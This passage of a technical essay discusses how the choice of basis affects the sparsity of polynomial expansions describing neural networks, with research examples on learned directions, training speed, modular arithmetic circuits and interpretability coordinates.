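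Γ = A·I + B·wwᵀ.

For steps of the sizes they study, A stays close to 1, and B grows with the square of the step size. If k₀ is the kernel before the step, the new one is approximately

k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^(1/2)x, Γ^(1/2)x′).

The step therefore has the same effect as stretching the inputs along w before applying the old kernel. It makes w a leading principal component, the favourable case in Rizzi and colleagues' results.

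For ReLU neurons, the new kernel's eigenvalues for linear functions can be computed exactly. The eigenvalue is (A + B)/(4d) for w·x and A/(4d) for linear functions of perpendicular directions. If B is nine times A, the learned direction's eigenvalue is ten times as large as the others. The kernel's leading eigenfunction is the length |x| before the step, and afterwards it includes a small quadratic part that depends on w·x. The network therefore also becomes better at fitting quadratic functions of w·x, although only the degree-1 part of the target produced the step.

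The result doesn't cover h₂(w·x), whose degree-1 coefficient is zero. Lobo and colleagues also assume g is bounded, but they tested the unbounded function 2t² + 3t + 4 sin(2t) with 300 inputs. As the number of training samples grew, the test error of a trained network with 400 hidden neurons approached that of the stretched kernel. The comparison favours the kernel at small sample sizes, because the kernel's formula uses the true w, which the network has to learn from data.

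### Storing exponentially many terms in a small circuit

Factoring an expansion can also shorten it, as rotation does. The inner product modulo 2 has 4ⁿ terms, but written as a product of n factors it needs only 4n numbers. *Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (Exenberger, Ranftl and Peharz, 2026) builds a trainable model on this idea. The model divides the inputs at random into small groups and gives each group several ordinary polynomial expansions. Later layers alternate between multiplying functions of separate groups and taking weighted sums of the results. The model is equivalent to one long expansion in the fixed basis, but it never has to be multiplied out.

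The same structure can store a learned direction without rotating the axes. If S and T are the parts of w·x that come from the first and second halves of the inputs, then

(S + T)² = S² + 2ST + T².

When the hundred inputs of h₂(w·x) are split into two halves, each term is either a function of one half or a product of functions of the separate halves. Each half can be split again in the same way, down to single inputs. These 99 splits represent all 5,050 coefficients.

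Independent inputs also make averages easy to compute, because the mean of a product of functions of separate inputs is the product of their means. One pass through the circuit therefore gives the exact mean, and similar passes give the variance and the Sobol indices. On a test function with 100 inputs, this took less than a second. Estimating the indices of an ordinary neural network from 10⁸ random samples took hours and was less accurate.

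The circuit also works with far more inputs than standard expansions can handle. On another test function, with 10,000 training samples, a standard truncated expansion failed at 250 inputs, the best sparse method worked up to 750, and the circuit still worked at 2,000. Exenberger and colleagues then trained the circuit to predict the results of two physics simulations with 4,096 inputs each. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the size of the output. A U-Net is a network designed for images.

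| Model | Flow through porous material | Steady-state diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deep polynomial chaos | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| U-Net | about 0.00007 | about 0.00007 |

Exenberger and colleagues call the accuracy comparable to a multilayer perceptron's, which is fair for the flow problem but not for diffusion, where the error is 30 times as large. The inputs in both simulations are correlated, so the exact formulas for Sobol indices don't apply. Training is also unreliable, because multiplying many layers of polynomials can make the outputs vanish or explode. Exenberger and colleagues trained several models from different random starting weights and discarded the runs that failed.

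Depth helps in a similar way with non-polynomial functions that have a suitable structure. *Learning Functions* (Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio, 2016) compares networks with one hidden layer to deep networks arranged as a binary tree. For a general function of d inputs with r continuous derivatives, guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters. If the function is itself a tree of smooth two-input functions, a deep network with the same tree needs only about ε^(−2/r). With 16 inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, these rates give 100 million and 10 parameters, ignoring constants that depend on d. The reduction requires the network's tree to match the function's, so whoever designs the network has to know which inputs belong together.

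## When the input coordinates are the right ones

Some functions, such as a medical score that multiplies a patient's age by a dose, depend on a few named inputs. The input coordinates suit these functions, and rotating the coordinates adds terms to their expansions.

### Rotation can create the spread

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are standard Gaussian inputs, their product x₁x₂x₃ belongs to the Hermite basis, so it has a single coefficient of 1. Now turn the first two axes by 45 degrees, with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Since x₁x₂ = (u² − v²)/2,

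x₁x₂x₃ = (1/√2) · h₂(u)x₃ − (1/√2) · h₂(v)x₃,

and two basis functions now hold half of the energy each. Almost any rotation that mixes all three axes makes all ten degree-3 coefficients non-zero. With a hundred inputs, a random rotation of all the axes produces 171,700 non-zero coefficients with a root mean square of 0.0024 and a participation ratio of roughly 16,000. The product then looks as much like noise as h₂(w·x) did in the input coordinates.

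The methods for finding learned directions don't prevent this. The gradient of x₁x₂x₃ is (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂) in the first three inputs and zero in the rest, so the average gradient outer product has eigenvalue 1 three times and eigenvalue 0 for the other 97 directions. As with the product (u·x)(v·x), this matrix identifies the right subspace but not the axes within it, so sampling errors determine which axes it returns. Looking for a single direction doesn't help either, because the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ on h₃(a·x) is √6 · a₁a₂a₃, and even the best direction, with equal weights on the three inputs, captures only 2/9 of the energy.

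The diagonal of P, the projection onto the learned subspace, provides a quick check. Entry i is 1 if the i-th input axis lies in the subspace and 0 if the axis is perpendicular to it. For x₁x₂x₃, the diagonal has three ones and 97 zeros, which suggests keeping the input axes. For a single direction with a hundred equal weights, every entry is 0.01.

### Charging for the basis

Any function f with mean square 1 has only one nonzero coefficient in some orthonormal basis, because f can be the first element and the Gram–Schmidt process can supply the others. This is true even if f's coefficients in the input coordinates have random signs. Simplicity may therefore seem to mean very little, since h₂(w·x) is simple in one set of axes and x₁x₂x₃ in another.

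The count should include the numbers that describe the basis as well as the coefficients, as in the earlier comparison of rotated expansions. A direction in d dimensions then takes d − 1 numbers to describe. A general function of degree 2 in a hundred inputs takes 5,050, and making it a basis element doesn't reduce that number, because the element itself still has to be described.

For quadratic functions, counting parameters shows exactly when rotation reduces their number. A sum of r h₂ terms along r perpendicular directions, with different coefficients, takes r numbers for the coefficients and, by the earlier count, r(d − r) + r(r − 1)/2 for the directions.

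| Function of 100 inputs | Coefficients, input axes | Coefficients, own axes | Numbers for the axes | Total, own axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 5,050 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Ten directions | 5,050 | 10 | 945 | 955 |
| Fifty directions | 5,050 | 50 | 3,725 | 3,775 |
| Random signs | 5,050 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 |

The last row is the function from the section on noise, whose coefficients have the same sizes as those of one direction but random signs. It needs only 100 coefficients instead of 5,050 when written along its eigenvectors, but specifying those axes takes another 4,950 numbers, so the total is still 5,050.

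Describing x₁x₂x₃ in the input coordinates takes one coefficient and the names of three inputs, because the axes themselves don't need to be specified. There are 161,700 ways to choose three inputs out of a hundred, so naming them takes about 17 bits. Specifying a single general direction takes 792 bits, even at only 8 bits per number.

This way of counting assumes that the weights follow no pattern. The direction with a hundred weights of 0.1 has a much shorter description, "all weights equal", and so do its coefficients. Trained weights rarely follow such a simple rule. Several functions can also share one basis. If a layer has 1,000 units that all depend on the same ten directions in a 100-dimensional space, 900 numbers specify the subspace for all of them, and each unit needs 55 degree-2 coefficients instead of 5,050.

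### Predicting how fast a network learns

A fixed basis can be useful even if it doesn't give the shortest description of the trained network. Karkada and colleagues used one to predict training times. Their axes were again the principal components, which depend on the data but not on the network. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian data with 200 inputs and on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small synthetic photographs. Each target was a single Hermite polynomial in the principal-component coordinates z₁, z₂, …. They counted the training steps until the mean squared error fell below 0.1.

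The prediction uses the polynomial's kernel eigenvalue λ from the previous section, which is a product of component variances times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. Karkada and colleagues computed the constants from the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network whose features hardly change during training. The features of their own networks did change, but the number of steps times the learning rate was still closely predictable and proportional to 1/√λ.

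In their Gaussian data, the 1st component had about 34 times the variance of the 50th. By this rule, a linear function of the 50th component takes about six times as long to learn as a linear function of the 1st. Changing the width, depth, learning rate, batch size or variances didn't affect the exponent, though most of these checks used a single training run. When they scaled the output so that the features barely moved, the learning time became proportional to 1/λ, as kernel theory predicts. Forcing the features to move more than usual gave an exponent of about −0.4, which they suspect depends on the other settings.

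Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, offer an explanation for the square root. They replace the network with a simpler model that rescales its inputs, forms all their products, and adds these up with trainable weights. For a linear target, only one input scale a and one output weight b matter. With s = √λ, they follow

da/dt = s·b(1 − s·a·b),  db/dt = s·a(1 − s·a·b).

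If a stays fixed, as in kernel regression, the error 1 − s·a·b shrinks at rate s²a², so the learning time is proportional to 1/λ. If a and b both change, each makes the other grow faster. They grow exponentially at rate s, so the learning time is proportional to 1/√λ, up to a logarithmic factor.

The model also predicts that a product zᵢzⱼ takes √2 times as long to learn as h₂(zᵢ), all else being equal, and this held in trained networks with one hidden layer. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, it predicts three drops in the error, separated by plateaus. The terms share their input scales, so learning z₁ speeds up the learning of z₁z₂. Real networks roughly followed this pattern. The predictions are less accurate for targets where individual neurons specialise in different inputs, because the model has no separate neurons.

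### Targets that are not aligned with the axes

The principal components succeed in these tests because of the data, not because the network is built to treat particular input axes differently. The first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian numbers, whose distribution is the same in every direction. If the data had equal variance in every direction, rotating the target wouldn't change the typical training time.

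Karkada and colleagues' targets also each have only one coefficient, so their results can't show whether a network learns the coefficients of a spread-out function one at a time or learns its direction as a whole. A target such as h₂((z₁ + z₅₀)/√2) could distinguish the two. Its energy is 1/4 on h₂(z₁), 1/2 on z₁z₅₀ and 1/4 on h₂(z₅₀). If the 1/√λ rule applied to each term separately, z₁z₅₀ would take about 6 times as long to learn as h₂(z₁), and h₂(z₅₀) about 34 times as long. If the network first found the direction and then used it for the whole function, all three coefficients would grow together.

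Some simpler cases suggest an intermediate answer. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) studies linear networks on data with one direction of higher variance. If its variance is 1 + ρ times that of the others, and the target has cosine c with it, the early learning speed is proportional to

√(1 + ((1 + ρ)² − 1)c²).

For ρ = 3, this is 4 if the target lies along the high-variance direction, 1 if it is perpendicular, and about 2.2 if the cosine between the two is 0.5. In the last case, the network first learns a direction tilted towards the high-variance direction and then has to correct the tilt.

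*Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses the target (w·x)² for a random direction w, where the variances of the input components follow a power law steeper than 1/i. The learner is a single squaring neuron, so it can't learn the coefficients separately. Its weights still move at very different speeds, because the variance of component i multiplies the rate of change of the i-th weight. The neuron becomes correlated with the target in a time of order log d, but the average error in the weights hardly changes until much later, when the weights on the low-variance components catch up.

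This delay affects the output less than the weights, because a component with little variance contributes little to the function. The neuron can therefore predict well while many of its weights are still wrong. The result suggests a network learns the high-variance part of a direction first, even if one neuron could represent the whole direction. A test with many neurons and targets like h₂((z₁ + z₅₀)/√2) would show whether this also happens in Karkada and colleagues' networks.

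### Modular addition

Arithmetic with remainders is a case where a well-chosen fixed basis reveals how the network works. In addition modulo p, the inputs x and y are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when x + y is divided by p. The network typically receives each number as a list of p values, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 elsewhere.

For odd p, the natural basis consists of the constant 1 and the waves √2 cos(2πkx/p) and √2 sin(2πkx/p), with frequencies k from 1 to (p − 1)/2. This basis is orthonormal if all p values of x are equally likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that these waves suit addition because adding a constant to x shifts each wave without mixing frequencies.

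In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solved modular addition of two numbers, a and b, using only a few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same for recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another. For two of the frequencies, waves in a + b fitted the last layer's values with relative errors below 1%.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the whole computation for networks with one hidden layer. They trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights followed a wave of a single frequency, cos(ωj + φ), where j is the number, ω = 2πk/23 and k is a whole number. Its output weights followed a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase, cos(ωj + 2φ).

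The doubled phase is easiest to understand if each neuron squares its input, as in much of their theory. The neuron then computes

(cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ))² = (1 + cos ω(x − y)) · (1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)).

The last wave depends on the sum x + y and has phase 2φ. Multiplying by the output weight for a candidate answer j and averaging over neurons with evenly spread phases cancels every term that still contains φ. What remains is

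½(1 + cos ω(x − y)) · cos ω(x + y − j).

The second cosine is largest when j is the correct answer. The first factor causes some errors, but the correct answer still scores highest once all 11 frequencies are added up. When x and y differ, and leaving out the common factor of ½, the correct answer scores 10.5, the answers 2x and 2y score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1.

Random starting weights contain all the frequencies. He et al. prove that these frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that a frequency grows fastest if it starts large and its phases are already close to the doubled relation.

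Networks can combine the waves in different ways, which researchers have described as separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these are versions of one method. Each neuron responds to a group of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network finds the answer by intersecting several such groups. The number of groups grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

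Not every neuron settles on one frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) considers a network with a single ReLU neuron and a prime modulus p of at least 5. If the neuron is active only for 0 + 0 and its output weights favour the wrong answers, training lowers its activation to zero, where it stays. Once the mean is subtracted, its input weights are a single spike at 0, which has the same energy at every frequency. For p = 23, each of the 11 frequencies has 1/11 of the energy. This happens with positive probability from random Gaussian starting weights. In a second construction, the neuron stays active but memorises one entry of the addition table.

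These examples don't contradict the findings for wide networks, since one neuron can't solve the task. But they do show that a flat Fourier spectrum can come from a very simple function of the original inputs, in this case a spike.

### Modular multiplication

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the same waves seemed uninformative for modular multiplication because of the order in which the numbers were arranged. In 2024, Doshi and colleagues had derived solutions that use every frequency, and Furuta and colleagues had found all frequencies in trained transformers.

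If p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of a single number g, modulo p. For p = 7 and g = 3, the powers 3⁰, 3¹, …, 3⁵ leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, modulo p − 1. For example, 2 and 4 have exponents 2 and 4, which add up to 6, or 0 modulo 6. Their product is therefore 3⁰ = 1 modulo 7, which matches the remainder of 2 × 4 = 8.

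Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113. The network's embedding is a table of vectors that represent the input numbers. Nguyen computed the embedding's Fourier spectrum twice, first with the numbers in their usual order and then with them ordered by discrete logarithm.

| Measure | Usual order | Discrete-log order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the embedding | 52.7 | 4.1 |
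| Frequencies well above the rest | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

With 56 frequencies in total, a ratio of 52.7 means the spectrum is almost completely flat. The reordered spectrum has four clear peaks, and the network appears to add exponents the way other networks add numbers. Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven main frequencies each. About 80% of the random starting weights tried for p = 113 led to this mechanism.

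The new order also takes few bits to describe. An arbitrary reordering of 112 numbers would take about 606 bits, which leaves enough freedom to produce accidental patterns. The discrete logarithm depends only on the choice of g, and a different g just relabels the frequencies, so the basis comes from the task and not from the network's weights.

Modular arithmetic only partly supports using the input coordinates, though. A neuron whose weight on input j is cos(ωj + φ) has non-zero weights on nearly all of its inputs, so it is spread out in those coordinates. The waves are a rotation of the input axes, but a person can choose this rotation before training.

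### Do networks have preferred coordinates?

For most tasks, nobody knows a suitable basis in advance, but the way the network is built may favour some coordinates. Researchers call the directions of these coordinates a privileged basis.

In hidden layers, the activation function is the main reason to expect learned directions to align with the neuron axes. Most networks apply it to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before this step changes the result. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested the effect by training small autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, with activation functions that acted along other directions. He then swept a cone through the space of activations and counted how many fell inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the new directions rather than the neuron axes. The compressed layer had no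 activation function directly before it, so the weights must have learned this arrangement.

Neuron axes can also work well in large language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They tested each set by replacing every other unit's activation with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, a number comparable to that of the sparse autoencoder features needed. Sets drawn from the layer's outputs, which are linear mixtures of its neurons' activations, had to be about 100 times as large. Subject–verb agreement is a narrow task, but the comparison shows how much the choice of coordinates within the same layer can matter.

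One can also argue for explanations that don't depend on coordinates. If we apply a reversible map to any layer's activations and undo it in the next layer, the network still computes the same function. An explanation that changes under this operation is partly about the choice of coordinates. Near a given input, smooth maps preserve the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one layer with respect to the previous one. The rank measures how many numbers from one layer affect the next. Over larger regions, the maps also preserve topological properties, such as whether the inputs that give a certain output form one connected piece or several.

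If any change of coordinates is allowed, we can always find coordinates in which a layer looks sparse, so we learn nothing about the network by finding them. The choice has to be restricted, and the restriction could come from the meaning of the inputs, the activation function or the length of the description the coordinates need. The expansions discussed so far allow only linear changes of coordinates. An invertible linear change preserves the number of learned directions but can change the number of nonzero coefficients.

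Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find better coordinates from the network itself. Their method works backwards from the last layer:

1. Whiten the activations of a layer with PCA and drop directions with almost no variance.
2. Compute the gradients of all the next layer's features with respect to these activations, over the whole dataset.
3. Rotate to the singular vectors of the gradients, and drop directions that hardly affect the next layer.
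4. Rescale each remaining direction by its singular value.

The singular vectors are the eigenvectors of an average gradient outer product, summed over all the features of the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues aimed to leave few connections between the features of neighbouring layers, and they compared the result with PCA alone.

The evidence was mixed on modular addition, where the right basis is known. In all five trained transformers, the new coordinates needed fewer connections than PCA through the attention layer, but they needed fewer through the following layer in only three. They were clearly better than PCA at isolating single frequencies in only one of the five.

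On CIFAR-10, the method needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks. It also found one direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, while PCA split this distinction among several directions. Setting the value along that direction to its average for the true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation that the direction represents this distinction.

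The method did not help much with language models. In GPT2-small, removing 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis caused only a limited loss of accuracy, and the new features were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form doesn't work for large language models.

One possible reason is that a network's features need not form a basis. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space whose axes stand for attributes such as size and furriness, so that each animal is a combination of attributes. Some later units may read the size, which also applies to houses, while others read the "elephant" direction to retrieve facts about elephants. One can write the activations as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, but adding the two sums would count everything twice. Halving every coefficient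 would correct the total, but the coefficients would no longer match the values that the later units read.

Two units in the same layer may need different coordinates, so it makes sense to choose them for each unit separately. A unit that reads only the size has one coefficient in the attribute axes, and no rotation can improve on that. Units that respond to elephants are hard to recognise in those axes, even if the attributes are the real features and the animals are only combinations of them. If such a unit computes h₂ of a direction with some weight on all 50 attributes, it has 1,275 coefficients in the attribute axes. It has only one coefficient when its own direction is used as an axis, though specifying that direction takes 49 numbers.
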